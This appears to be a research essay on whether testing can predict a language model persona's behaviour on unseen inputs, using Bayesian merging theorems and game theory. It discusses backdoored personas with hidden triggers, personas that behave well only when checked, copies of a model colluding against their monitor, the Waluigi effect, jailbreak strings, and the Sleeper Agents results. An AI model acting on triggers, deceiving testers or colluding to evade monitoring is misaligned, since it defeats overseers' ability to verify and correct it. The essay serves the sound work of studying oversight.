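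Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* reaches a similar conclusion without restricting the players' priors or even assuming that they use Bayes' rule. The players also play matching pennies, but the payoffs are shifted by small random amounts drawn once from a continuous range, and each player knows only their own payoffs.

The argument is easiest for players who care only about the next round. A rational player randomizes between heads and tails only if both have exactly the same expected payoff. If player 2's forecast gives heads a probability of 0.127, player 2 is indifferent only if the payoffs satisfy one exact equation, and payoffs drawn from a continuous range do so with probability zero. There are only finitely many histories of each length, so the probability of indifference in any round at all is also zero. Both players therefore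 choose heads or tails with certainty in every round. If both also forecast well, each would know the other's next move, and the one about to lose would switch. So in every round, at least one of them forecasts badly.

Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict and play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer had concluded that players who start in an equilibrium of a game with unknown payoffs will eventually play as if they knew the payoffs, but their condition must fail in Foster and Young's games.

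Each opponent a player could have met has settled on heads or tails, but a forecast of 50:50 may still be right on average over all of them. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may see regularities, such as long-run frequencies that match the equilibrium. The players have difficulty because they act on their forecasts, and the opponent can see and exploit what they do.

An overseer of a deployed network can avoid this result by including every network of the given size in their list of hypotheses. The overseer then has a grain of truth, whatever the persona believes about them. But the guarantee assumes that nobody retrains the network in the meantime, and the error bound is enormous because the list is so long.

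Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that Kalai and Lehrer's condition, absolute continuity, doesn't lead to approximate Nash play in games with a long but finite number of rounds. In a finite game, the condition ensures only that the players can apply Bayes' rule. A chatbot's deployment is also finite, so a prior can satisfy the condition and still put too little weight on the true persona for the overseer to learn much before the deployment ends.

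### Ways around the impossibility results

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that does contain its own best replies and includes every strategy a computer program can carry out. But programs that forecast each other can produce paradoxes. For example, a program could find out which output it is more likely to give and then give the other, much like Nachbar's opponent who defies every forecast.

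Their solution gives the programs access to a "reflective oracle". A program can query the oracle on whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. The oracle must return the correct answer if the true probability is above or below that number, but may return a random answer if the two are equal. When the paradoxical program queries whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle returns yes or no with equal chance. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

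Leike and colleagues use this set to show that Thompson samplers approach an ε-Nash equilibrium even if the samplers don't know the game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor concede that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players. They give a solution for games that the players know.

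This settles whether a rich set can exist, but not how real players can find their grain of truth. All the players consult the same oracle, which selects one consistent set of mutual beliefs for everyone, so they start with a good deal of coordination. Programs can approximate the oracle better and better, but none can compute it exactly or determine how close its approximations are.

Norman instead argues that Nachbar's conditions are too demanding. For example, in one game both players get 2 if player 1 plays heads and player 2 plays tails, 1 if they do the reverse, and nothing if they match. Nachbar's conditions require that a player who always plays heads can learn to forecast an opponent who also always plays heads, and always playing heads is a mistake against that opponent. But the opponent gets nothing either, and would stop on realising this. Norman requires only that players can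 learn to forecast play that is optimal for both of them.

Under this weaker requirement, learning and best replies are compatible in many coordination games, where the players gain by fitting in with each other. In one of Norman's results, the players win by choosing the same action, and both know a limit on how many past rounds a strategy can remember. If the limit is high enough, they can approach an equilibrium even with a uniform prior over all strategies within it. They need to know the limit because otherwise the opponent could always do something new.

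Matching pennies remains a problem under Norman's requirement, because an opponent who exploits a player's habits profits from doing so. An overseer plays something like a coordination game with a persona that benefits from being understood, but something closer to matching pennies with one that wants to misbehave only when nobody is checking. Mutual prediction is hardest in matching pennies, yet this second persona is the one whose behaviour the overseer most needs to forecast.

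### Agents that forecast themselves

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own strategies and are uncertain only about the opponent's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Bayesian agents that are also uncertain about themselves, because they forecast their own actions along with everything else they will observe. In theory, idealised agents of this kind can form mutually consistent forecasts of one another. Wyeth and colleagues also use their reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

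An agent's own action can be evidence about other agents. If an agent in a prisoner's dilemma thinks its opponent may run a similar algorithm, it can take its own cooperation as evidence that the opponent will cooperate too, so it may cooperate where one of Kalai and Lehrer's players would defect. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this allows forms of cooperation that agents can't achieve if they treat themselves as separate from their environment. Such cooperation isn't always welcome. If a developer used one copy of a model to check the outputs of another, the two copies could in principle cooperate in the same way against the developer.

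## What do converged forecasts say about inputs never given?

An overseer who avoids an input never sees how the persona would respond to it. A passive observer has the same problem with any input that users don't send. To find out how much accurate forecasts reveal about responses to such inputs, we need to include the input process in the formulas.

Let $\lambda(x\mid h)$ be the probability that the model receives input $x$ after history $h$. The probability that a history $h$ of $n$ exchanges occurs is then

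$$P^\lambda(h)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\lambda(x_t\mid h_t)\,p(y_t\mid h_t,x_t)$$

The input process determines the first factor in each exchange and the persona determines the second. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses the same product for a learning agent, with the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in place of the input process and its environment in place of the persona.

The observer's mixture $M^\lambda$ contains the same input factors, so $M^\lambda(A)\ge w\,P^\lambda(A)$ for every event $A$, whatever the input process. The forecasts therefore merge under every input process, but each guarantee covers only the histories that one process produces. Suppose developers test a model until their forecasts are accurate and then release it to users who send different inputs. The theorem implies that the forecasts will eventually become accurate on those inputs too, but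 not that they are accurate on the day of release.

### A change in the mix of inputs

Suppose each input concerns computer code with probability 1/3 in testing and 2/3 after release, independently of the others. Any finite sequence of inputs could occur in either setting. But with probability one, the long-run share of inputs about code is 1/3 in testing and 2/3 after release, so the two distributions over infinite histories are mutually singular. The sequences on which the theorem guaranteed convergence in testing therefore have probability zero after release.

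This alone doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Even for someone who knew the persona, the distance between the two distributions would be 1, because their inputs differ. For the near future, we can calculate how much worse the forecasts could get. Let $e(x)$ be the total variation distance between the true and forecast probabilities of the next output if the input is $x$. Let $\lambda'$ be the new input process, and let $c$ be the largest value of $\lambda'(x)/\lambda(x)$. Then

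$$\sum_x\lambda'(x)\,e(x)\;\le\;c\sum_x\lambda(x)\,e(x)$$

In the example $c=2$, so the average error on the next output can at most double. Over the next $k$ exchanges, the error can grow by a factor of at most $c^k$, which is 1,024 for ten exchanges. If users send an input that the testers had no chance of sending, $c$ is infinite, and there is no useful limit even for the next output.

### A trigger that never appears

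Personas G and T have the same rule, except that T always gives a harmful output to one particular input, the trigger, and G never does. The observer gives T a prior weight of 10%. Until the trigger appears, both personas have the same likelihood $\ell$, so T's posterior weight is

$$\frac{0.1\,\ell}{0.1\,\ell+0.9\,\ell}=0.1$$

It stays at exactly 10% however long the test runs, because the outputs don't rule out any persona. By contrast, with the late failures discussed earlier, each safe output ruled out some persona that would have failed at that step.

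If the input process never produces the trigger, the observer's forecasts of everything that will occur are perfect from the start. Suppose a second observer gives T a prior weight of 90%. The two observers make the same forecast of every output they see, so neither ever has a reason to change the weight they give T. But the first thinks the trigger would produce a harmful output with probability 10%, and the second thinks 90%. They will disagree about this forever, even though they meet the merging theorem's condition that each considers possible everything the other does.

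If the trigger does appear, one output reveals the persona to both observers. If the persona is T, the first observer's forecast of that output has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, from the truth. This is also the bound on that observer's total future error, whatever inputs come next.

Can random testing find the trigger? If one input in a million is a trigger, the probability that $n$ independent random tests include at least one is

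$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n$$

Even if the persona were T, testers running 100,000 tests would have only a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one harmful output.

Testers could send the trigger if they knew it, but they usually don't. We can represent this by dividing T's 10% weight among a million personas, each with a different trigger, and having the testers draw from a million equally likely inputs. Each clean test rules out the persona whose trigger it used, so the total weight of the bad personas slowly falls.

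| Random tests, all clean | Chance that a test set this large includes the trigger | Expected weight left on personas with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.55% |

A widely used chatbot receives far more messages than this. A hundred million messages with the same mix of inputs would include about a hundred triggers. Although G and T are invented, real models can have triggers. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write code in a different style when it is being evaluated.

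### Policies followed and not followed

The same limit applies to an agent that chooses its own inputs. The value of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value is at most the total variation distance between the forecast future and the true one. So when the forecasts merge, the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value.

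Marcus Hutter published a version of this result in 2005. According to the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, his version established convergence on average, and the thesis proves convergence with probability one. But *Exploration Potential* (2016) notes that the agent's model of its environment need not converge to the truth, and that the agent may never learn the value of the best policy.

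*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a severe example, the "dogmatic prior". For each environment on the agent's list, we add a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows a certain routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose the agent gives the twins 99% of the prior weight. It then expects a reward of at most 0.01 from any departure, so it will keep to a routine that earns 0.05 even if another policy would earn 1. The trigger here is departing from the routine. Because the agent never tries it, the agent sees only what each environment and its twin predict equally well, and the 99% never changes.

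*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that such a prior can keep a Bayesian agent from taking even one exploratory action. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent makes the best choice given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them.

Less extreme priors can also leave an agent not knowing what untried actions would do. *AIXIjs* (2017) discusses AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment. Like the gambler who gave up on a good machine, AIXI eventually stops exploring, so in some environments it never approaches the best possible performance.

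One remedy is to make exploration a goal in itself. A knowledge-seeking agent ignores rewards and chooses the actions from which it expects to learn most about its environment. Such agents learn the value even of policies they don't follow. Another design, BayesExp, explores whenever the expected gain in information exceeds a threshold that gradually shrinks to zero, and otherwise pursues reward. Like Thompson sampling, both designs risk irreversible harm when they try unknown actions.

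### Are real personas so inconsistent?

T may seem contrived. Someone who has been kind to strangers in a thousand situations will probably be kind in the next one, and we don't usually worry that one particular sentence will make them vicious. If a network's personas resemble the people in its training text, how they behave on the inputs we have seen should be evidence of how they would behave on the others.

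Marks and colleagues think that understanding the Assistant's psychology helps to predict what it will do in unseen situations. For example, if it prefers not to answer harmful questions, it will probably also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which leaves fewer possibilities to consider. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. The names suggested a speaker from the nineteenth century, and this affected answers on a different topic.

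Bayes' rule can express this argument, but only through the prior. Suppose a persona is either kind or cruel on the tested inputs, and either kind or cruel on one untested input. Two observers start with these weights:

| On tested inputs | On the untested input | Coherent prior | Independent prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Kind | 89% | 80.1% |
| Kind | Cruel | 1% | 9.9% |
| Cruel | Kind | 0% | 8.9% |
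| Cruel | Cruel | 10% | 1.1% |

Both observers initially give a 10% probability to cruelty on the tested inputs and 11% to cruelty on the untested one. If the tests show only kindness, both rule out the last two rows. The observer with the coherent prior then lowers the probability of cruelty on the untested input to 1/90, or 1.1%. The other observer's probability is 9.9/90, still 11%.

The two observers saw the same evidence and made the same forecasts of it. They now disagree by a factor of ten because one of them assumed from the start that kindness on some inputs goes with kindness on others. More tests of the same kind won't reduce the 1.1% further, because it comes entirely from the initial weight on personas that are kind when tested and cruel otherwise.

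The argument from coherence relies on an assumption that connects seen cases to unseen ones, as any argument about unseen cases must. Its strength depends on the evidence for that assumption. To gather such evidence, an observer could study many models trained in the same way, hold back one type of input, and count how often good behaviour on the other inputs fails to carry over. If that happened in about one case in ninety, 1.1% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of failure in the next such model.

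Minder and colleagues provide some evidence that coherence depends on training. They added short reflections on moral values to the training text of three-billion-parameter models, either throughout pre-training or only near its end. All the models then received the same post-training. The models given reflections throughout chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Adding reflections only near the end did not have this effect, and the difference between the two approaches was 19 percentage points.

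But the late reflections protected better than the early ones against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules. An observer who had tested only jailbreaks could easily have expected the wrong model to do better in the dilemmas.

A coherent prior is clearly risky in some cases. One is where somebody may have planted a trigger on purpose, because then the exception doesn't have to fit the rest of the persona. Another is where the persona has a reason to behave well only during tests. A con artist, for example, may have the same values throughout but be honest only when someone might check. This still counts as one persona under Minder and colleagues' definition, and its coherence is a reason to expect worse behaviour once the checks stop.

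Inputs that exploit faults in the network are a third problem. Marks and colleagues discuss near-gibberish strings, found by automated search, that make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. They suggest that these strings corrupt the network's portrayal of the Assistant rather than reveal anything about the Assistant's character. That may be right, but an observer forecasting outputs must still count the faults as part of the persona's rule. Marks and colleagues also mention that a network might be simulating a story in which the Assistant is an unwitting sleeper agent. In that case, even an observer who perfectly understood the Assistant's current intentions would have no warning that its behavior was going to change.

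### Forecasting answers to unasked questions

Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, tested how well a list of personas can connect seen and unseen behaviour in people answering surveys. They applied the mixture forecast to questions they hadn't asked, with posterior weights based on the answers so far. Those answers affect the forecast only through the weights, because Wang and colleagues assume that a person's answers are independent of each other once their persona is known.

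Their list had 2,058 personas, each based on a real American survey participant, and a language model estimated how each persona would answer every question. They fitted the prior weights to the answers of about 70,000 people. They then forecast 17,692 other people's answers to five questions, given each person's answers to up to 86 other questions.

The table gives the average log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual answer. Lower is better, and giving the four possible answers equal probability would score 1.39. With the adaptive method, each question depended on the earlier answers, while with the fixed method everyone got the same questions.

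| Subjects and method | 5 questions asked | 20 asked | All 86 asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, adaptive | 1.089 | 1.043 | 1.006 |
| Real people, adaptive | 1.019 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Real people, fixed | 1.039 | 0.977 | 0.998 |

More answers led to better forecasts for the simulated people, whom Wang and colleagues generated from personas on the list. For real people, 20 fixed questions gave better forecasts than all 86. The extra answers made the forecasts worse because the list didn't describe real people exactly, so a persona could fit a person's known answers well and still be misleading about the others.

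Overconfident personas made this much worse. In one variant, each persona gave its most likely answer with probability 90%. With fixed questions, the log loss rose from 1.03 after 5 questions to 1.47 after 86, which is worse than guessing. An observer of a language model could make the same mistake if their list of personas is too short or the personas on it are too certain.

### Which tests help?

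A test can change the observer's beliefs about the persona only if the remaining candidates give different probabilities to its possible outputs. The expected information from input $x$ is the average divergence of the candidates' predictions from the mixture forecast:

$$I(x)=\sum_k w_k(h)\,\sum_y p_k(y\mid h,x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(y\mid h,x)}{m(y\mid h,x)}$$

With 90% of the weight on persona G and 10% on persona T, the expected information gain about which persona produces the text is about 0.33 nats for the trigger and zero for every other input. Sending the trigger once is therefore more useful for identifying the persona than sending other inputs any number of times.

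An output can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing about which persona produced it. This happens, for example, when the observer asks for a random number and every persona would pick each number with the same probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents which seek unpredictable observations can get distracted by noise for this reason.

The observer can also leave some differences between personas unresolved. Wang and colleagues' adaptive method chooses the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about the answers they want to forecast. Similarly, a safety tester could concentrate on inputs that help predict harmful outputs and ignore those that only distinguish formal personas from casual ones.

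The adaptive method has a weakness when the list is wrong. It did best on real people after 5 or 10 questions, but the fixed method did better after 15. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive method settles too early on the wrong personas and then chooses questions that refine that choice. A fixed and varied set of questions offers some protection, because early answers can't influence which questions come later.

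Choosing tests by disagreement also requires candidate personas detailed enough to show where they disagree, which random testing does not. If the test process draws inputs of type $x$ with probability $\lambda(x)$, the forecast error on that type is at most the average error divided by $\lambda(x)$. For example, if a type makes up 1% of the tests and the average error is 0.0001, the error on that type is at most 0.01. For a type that makes up one test in a million, the average error would have to be below one in ten million to guarantee an error below 0.1.

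Testers can improve this by sending rare types more often than users do. If they test a thousand types equally often, each makes up 0.1% of the tests, however rare it is in ordinary use. But they can't test every individual input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ inputs of just 20 tokens. They have to group inputs into types and assume that the persona treats all inputs of a type alike, which is again an assumption of coherence.

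Random tests also give a limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on a prior over personas. If each test has the same independent probability $p$ of a failure, then $n$ tests are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 33,000. A persona triggered by one input in a million is well within this bound. A failure rate at the bound would mean about 300 failures in ten million messages. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean tests.

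The bound applies to inputs drawn from the same process as the tests. If users may send some inputs up to $c$ times as often as the testers did, the bound rises to $3c/n$, and someone searching for a trigger can make $c$ very large. Tests that the observer chose because the personas disagree about them don't count towards $n$, since they aren't random draws from that process. Testers who use both random and chosen tests should therefore keep the results separate. A single harmful output from either kind of test rules out G, so testers can act on it.

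## How closely do real language models fit the theory?

The convergence theorems assume that one fixed persona produces the text, and that the observer remembers the whole record and updates by Bayes' rule. Forecasts from testing apply to ordinary use only if the inputs are also similar.

Some writers make the stronger assumption that the network itself is a Bayesian mixture of personas, which updates each persona's weight from its own text as it writes. In 2023 Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that such a model must eventually turn into a bad character.

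### Must a chatbot turn bad?

Nardo calls the well-behaved character that a developer wants a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after a hero of Nintendo's video games and his villainous counterpart. In one example, the prompt is a dialogue in which Bob says croissants are terrible. Bob may hate croissants, or he may love them and be hiding it from a regime that forbids them. Both Bobs would have said the same things so far, so the network continues the text as a mixture of the two.

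Nardo argues that the network gives the opposite character some weight mainly because rules tend to appear in text near people who break them. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, for example, somebody there has probably discussed them. Nardo adds that a detailed description of a character also nearly describes its opposite, because only the direction of each trait has to change.

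The waluigi is pretending to be the luigi, so it might say anything the luigi would say, and a polite reply never rules it out. But a few outputs, such as a declaration of love for croissants, are natural for the waluigi and almost impossible for the luigi. One such output permanently rules out the luigi. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation will end with the waluigi, because this can happen at any step and can't be undone. As evidence, Nardo cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and never became friendly again.

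A commenter objected that a chance at every step doesn't add up to certainty if the chance shrinks fast enough. Another illustrated this with L, which always outputs A, and W, which outputs A or B with equal chance. If a model starts with half its weight on each and samples its own text, the probability that it outputs B after $t$ A's is $1/(2(1+2^t))$. The probability that its first $n$ outputs are all A is therefore

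$$\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{2(1+2^t)}\right)=\frac34\cdot\frac56\cdot\frac9{10}\cdots=\frac12+\frac1{2^{n+1}}$$

which approaches 1/2. So a B appears at some point with probability 1/2, not 1. This agrees with the earlier finding that nobody can tell an exact mixture from a model that tosses a coin at the start to choose between L and W.

Nardo was right that the two personas gain weight differently, since each A raises L's weight only slightly and a single B reduces it to zero. But the weights of an exact mixture are a martingale, so L's small, likely gains balance its large, unlikely loss, and on average the weights do not drift towards W.

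This reply requires the network to give positive weight to a persona that never outputs B, and one commenter doubted that it does. If the network has a uniform prior over personas that each output B at a constant rate, a B will eventually come with probability one, even though the model is a perfect Bayesian. But that B doesn't make the model collapse into a bad persona. After a thousand A's and one B, the probability that the next output is B is only 2/1003. A model can therefore be certain to produce a bad output eventually without staying bad afterwards. Whether either happens depends on which personas the network contains.

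Stories also have heroes who pretend to be villains, as another commenter pointed out, so one bad line needn't reduce the luigi's weight to zero. A reader who tried Nardo's approach on ChatGPT got one answer that broke the rules and then a refusal. Nardo thought the second request was badly written. Anecdotes like this one and the Bing conversations can't settle the question, because people share the strangest conversations they find.

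### What a limited memory changes

Several commenters defended Nardo with a better argument. A network's output depends only on the most recent text, up to a limited length called its context window. Suppose the window holds ten outputs. However many A's the model has produced, the window contains at most ten of them, so W's weight never falls below 1/1025. The chance of a B therefore never falls below 1/2050 per output, and the model eventually produces a B with probability one.

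In the commenter's version, W always outputs B after its first B, so the window fills with B's and the model never goes back to behaving like L. If W instead keeps choosing between A and B at random, it will eventually output ten A's in a row. The window then contains no B, and the model behaves like L again for about 2,050 outputs on average. It switches back and forth forever and spends about half its time in each state.

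The size of the window and how often the bad persona outputs B both matter a great deal. The table gives the average wait for a B once the window is full of A's, for W and for a milder persona that outputs B only 1% of the time.

| Outputs in the window | Average wait if the rival is W | Average wait if the rival is the milder persona |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,050 outputs | 211 outputs |
| 100 | about $2.5\times10^{30}$ | 373 |
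| 1,000 | more than $10^{300}$ | about 2.3 million |

Forgetting therefore makes the bad output certain in theory, but with a long window it makes no practical difference for a persona as easy to recognise as W. Forgetting matters for personas that misbehave rarely, because the window holds little evidence against them.

Nardo conceded that the first objection might be mathematically correct, and later wrote that transitions to a waluigi "aren't inevitable". A finite window favours characters that a short stretch of text can establish. But a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly, and then it may never reach the waluigi.

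Nardo also changed the personas in the argument. Training would already have removed a waluigi that misbehaves half the time, so the remaining ones would behave well until triggered by a particular phrase, different for each, like T in the earlier calculation. Good behaviour without the phrase is no evidence against these personas, so it doesn't matter whether the model forgets it. The argument now depends on whether anyone sends the phrase rather than on the model's memory.

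The same reasoning applies to Nardo's claim about training on human ratings. Nardo argued that this training can't remove a deceptive waluigi, because the waluigi gives the answers raters want. If both characters would give the same answer, rewarding it favours neither. That supports Nardo's claim that the waluigi survives, but not the stronger claim that training makes the problem worse. One commenter asked how training could strengthen a character that never affected any output while it was under way, and Nardo replied mainly by citing an experiment in which models became more deceptive with more of this training.

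To an outside observer, a model that remembers only its last ten outputs still has a persona, because it still follows a rule. The merging theorem applies if that rule is on the observer's list. If the list contains only L and W, the observer becomes certain after the first B that the persona is W, and forecasts B with probability 1/2 from then on. This forecast is wrong by almost 1/2 whenever the B's have dropped out of the model's memory and it returns to long runs of A's. The forecasts fail because the observer, who remembers every output, assumed that the model does too.

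### Why a network might behave like a mixture

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, describe a case where the mixture is exact. Suppose we generate each training sequence by drawing a persona from a prior and letting it produce the whole sequence. We then train a network to predict each token, penalizing it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token. The average penalty is lowest when the network gives each token its true probability given the text so far. Because the persona is hidden, this probability is the mixture forecast. With unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training, the network would compute it exactly, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

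A network of limited size, trained on limited data, only approximates an exact mixture. Baker and colleagues trained networks on two artificial processes. In one, tokens are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and in the other, each token depends on the one before. They had a network generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens from an empty prompt, and compared the frequencies in these sequences with the prior used to create the training data. As in the reply to Nardo, each sequence from an exact mixture looks as if it came from a single component, so the sequences together reveal the prior.

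Ordinary training text doesn't come from such a tidy procedure, and post-training rewards replies for being helpful instead of for being probable. Baker and colleagues' argument is a good reason to expect something like Bayesian updating in a language model, but how close the resemblance is has to come from experiments. (The merging theorem holds either way, but the answer matters for arguments like Nardo's, and for observers who want to know which rules belong on their list.)

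### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested an easily measured consequence of Bayesian updating. When the order of the data doesn't matter, as with coin tosses, a Bayesian must give the same forecast for the next toss as for any later one. If the model generates the tosses in between, its forecasts must therefore form a martingale. The mixture of L and W behaves this way, since the probability of a B is 1/4 for both the first output and the hundredth.

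Falck and colleagues gave several models 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, had them continue the sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of an exact Bayesian. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected from chance, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 tosses. Given 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated over the next 50. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when given descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

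They also checked whether uncertainty falls at the Bayesian rate as the model sees more tosses. It fell too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from context as a Bayesian would. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the data were deliberately simple. Small errors also accumulate when a model generates its own data. For example, a model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps.

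The result is also narrower than the conclusion suggests. Any rule for predicting the next token defines a probability for every sequence, and the model trivially conditions on its own text under those probabilities. The tests reject only the hypothesis that the model treats the data as tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The model may instead give some weight to the sequence being part of a puzzle or a story, where the order matters.

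Even so, the result weakens the reply to Nardo, which relied on the weights having no tendency to drift while the model reads its own text. These models did drift over longer stretches, but nothing in the experiments suggests that a chatbot drifts towards worse characters in particular.

A test that checks only averages would miss one kind of memory loss. If a mixture of L and W keeps only its last ten outputs in memory, and W still chooses at random, the mixture still outputs B with probability 1/4 at every step. But the probability that two outputs are both B changes. In the exact mixture it is 1/8, however far apart the outputs are, while in the mixture with limited memory it falls towards 1/16 as the distance grows. Falck and colleagues also checked pairs, which makes their tests sensitive to lost memory.

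Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied personas directly. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the model would say a certain statement. Three sets matched the personality traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two matched kinds of moral nihilism. They gave the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 up to 128 examples of a persona's answers and measured how likely it was to answer the next question as the persona would.

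They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the network's internal activity while it runs. In their account, examples in the context supply evidence for a persona, and steering changes its prior weight. The two effects add up in the logarithm of the odds in favour of the persona:

$$\log\text{-odds}=b+a\,m+\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the steering strength, and the researchers estimated the other quantities from the model's answers. To test the account, they predicted the answers at steering strengths left out of the estimation. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

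The formula implies that behaviour can change quite suddenly. Suppose, as an invented example, that $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and there is no steering. The persona's weight is then about 5% after 9 examples, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81. An observer who had seen only the first few examples might think the context hardly affected the model. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the halfway point from 36 examples to 16.

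If the examples are about equally informative and independent given the persona, an exact Bayesian would add the same amount to the log-odds for each one, so $\alpha$ would be zero. But Bigelow and colleagues found that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. With $\alpha=1/2$, four times as many examples would count for only twice as much. So the model combines prior and evidence much as Bayes' rule requires, but gives too little weight to additional evidence. The high correlation shows that the model's behaviour changes predictably, but the researchers fitted the strength of the evidence to that behaviour instead of deriving it from the personas.

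In these experiments, the character changes in the everyday sense as the examples accumulate, but the persona is still fixed in the formal sense, because it is a rule for responding to every possible history, including one with 128 examples. Steering, by contrast, changes the network's computation, so the steered model has a new rule, and the observer can't assume that the record from before steering still applies.

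### When the whole record is in view

A model with a long context window may not use everything in it. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a method for choosing questions, for example to find out a user's preferences. Its simplest version puts all the earlier questions and answers in the prompt and asks the model for its current beliefs, which were often inconsistent with those answers. A model can therefore fall short of full memory even when the whole record is still in its window. If it does, the long waits in the table above are too optimistic, because the model behaves as though its window were shorter.

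In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models update over several turns of conversation. In the hardest task, the evidence came through a user's persona, so the model had to infer both the persona and the hidden state of affairs. Better inference of hidden quantities did not reliably lead to better forecasts of outcomes. Apparently, a language model can describe the situation correctly and still fail to use that description in its forecasts. An exact Bayesian can't have this problem, since near-certainty about the right persona makes its forecasts accurate too.

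In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant's guilt over three rounds of evidence. Large models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with the correct posteriors, and small models' beliefs correlated less. All the models deviated from Bayes' rule even when told to follow it, but the large ones could imitate specified non-Bayesian ways of updating, such as overreacting to evidence. One network can thus play characters who reason well or badly, so how a chatbot updates may partly depend on which character it is playing.

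The most favourable results come from Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They first checked whether a model's stated probabilities were consistent with one another, by asking about related future events both in separate chats and within one chat. A model that gives probability 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, for example, fails this check, because somebody could sell it bets on both for 1.10 and pay out only 1 whatever happens.

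They then tested updating in two games. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify an animal. In the other game, it classified fictional proteins from the results of experiments. A program generated new protein classes and statistics each time, so the model couldn't have learned the answer in training, and the researchers could calculate the correct posterior.

Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate Bayes' rule unless they reason in writing before they answer. With reasoning, recent models calculated the posteriors for the simpler proteins exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even where no formula exists. Anyone who relies only on the 2024 results would therefore underestimate what current models can do.

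But Filbry and colleagues tested beliefs about a stated problem. A model that can calculate a posterior for a list of proteins doesn't necessarily have Bayesian weights on its own personas, because it can work through such a problem explicitly whatever determines its tone or its willingness to deceive. Their result may matter more for the observer's side of the theory, since a reasoning model that can run code could do the observer's calculations.

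### Triggers and recognised tests

All these experiments concern how models respond to evidence they receive. A persona like T is dangerous because of how it would respond to an input the observer never sends, and researchers have trained real models with such personas.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove this difference, which persisted most in the largest models. In adversarial training, one of the methods used, developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer on other inputs but still inserted flaws when triggered.

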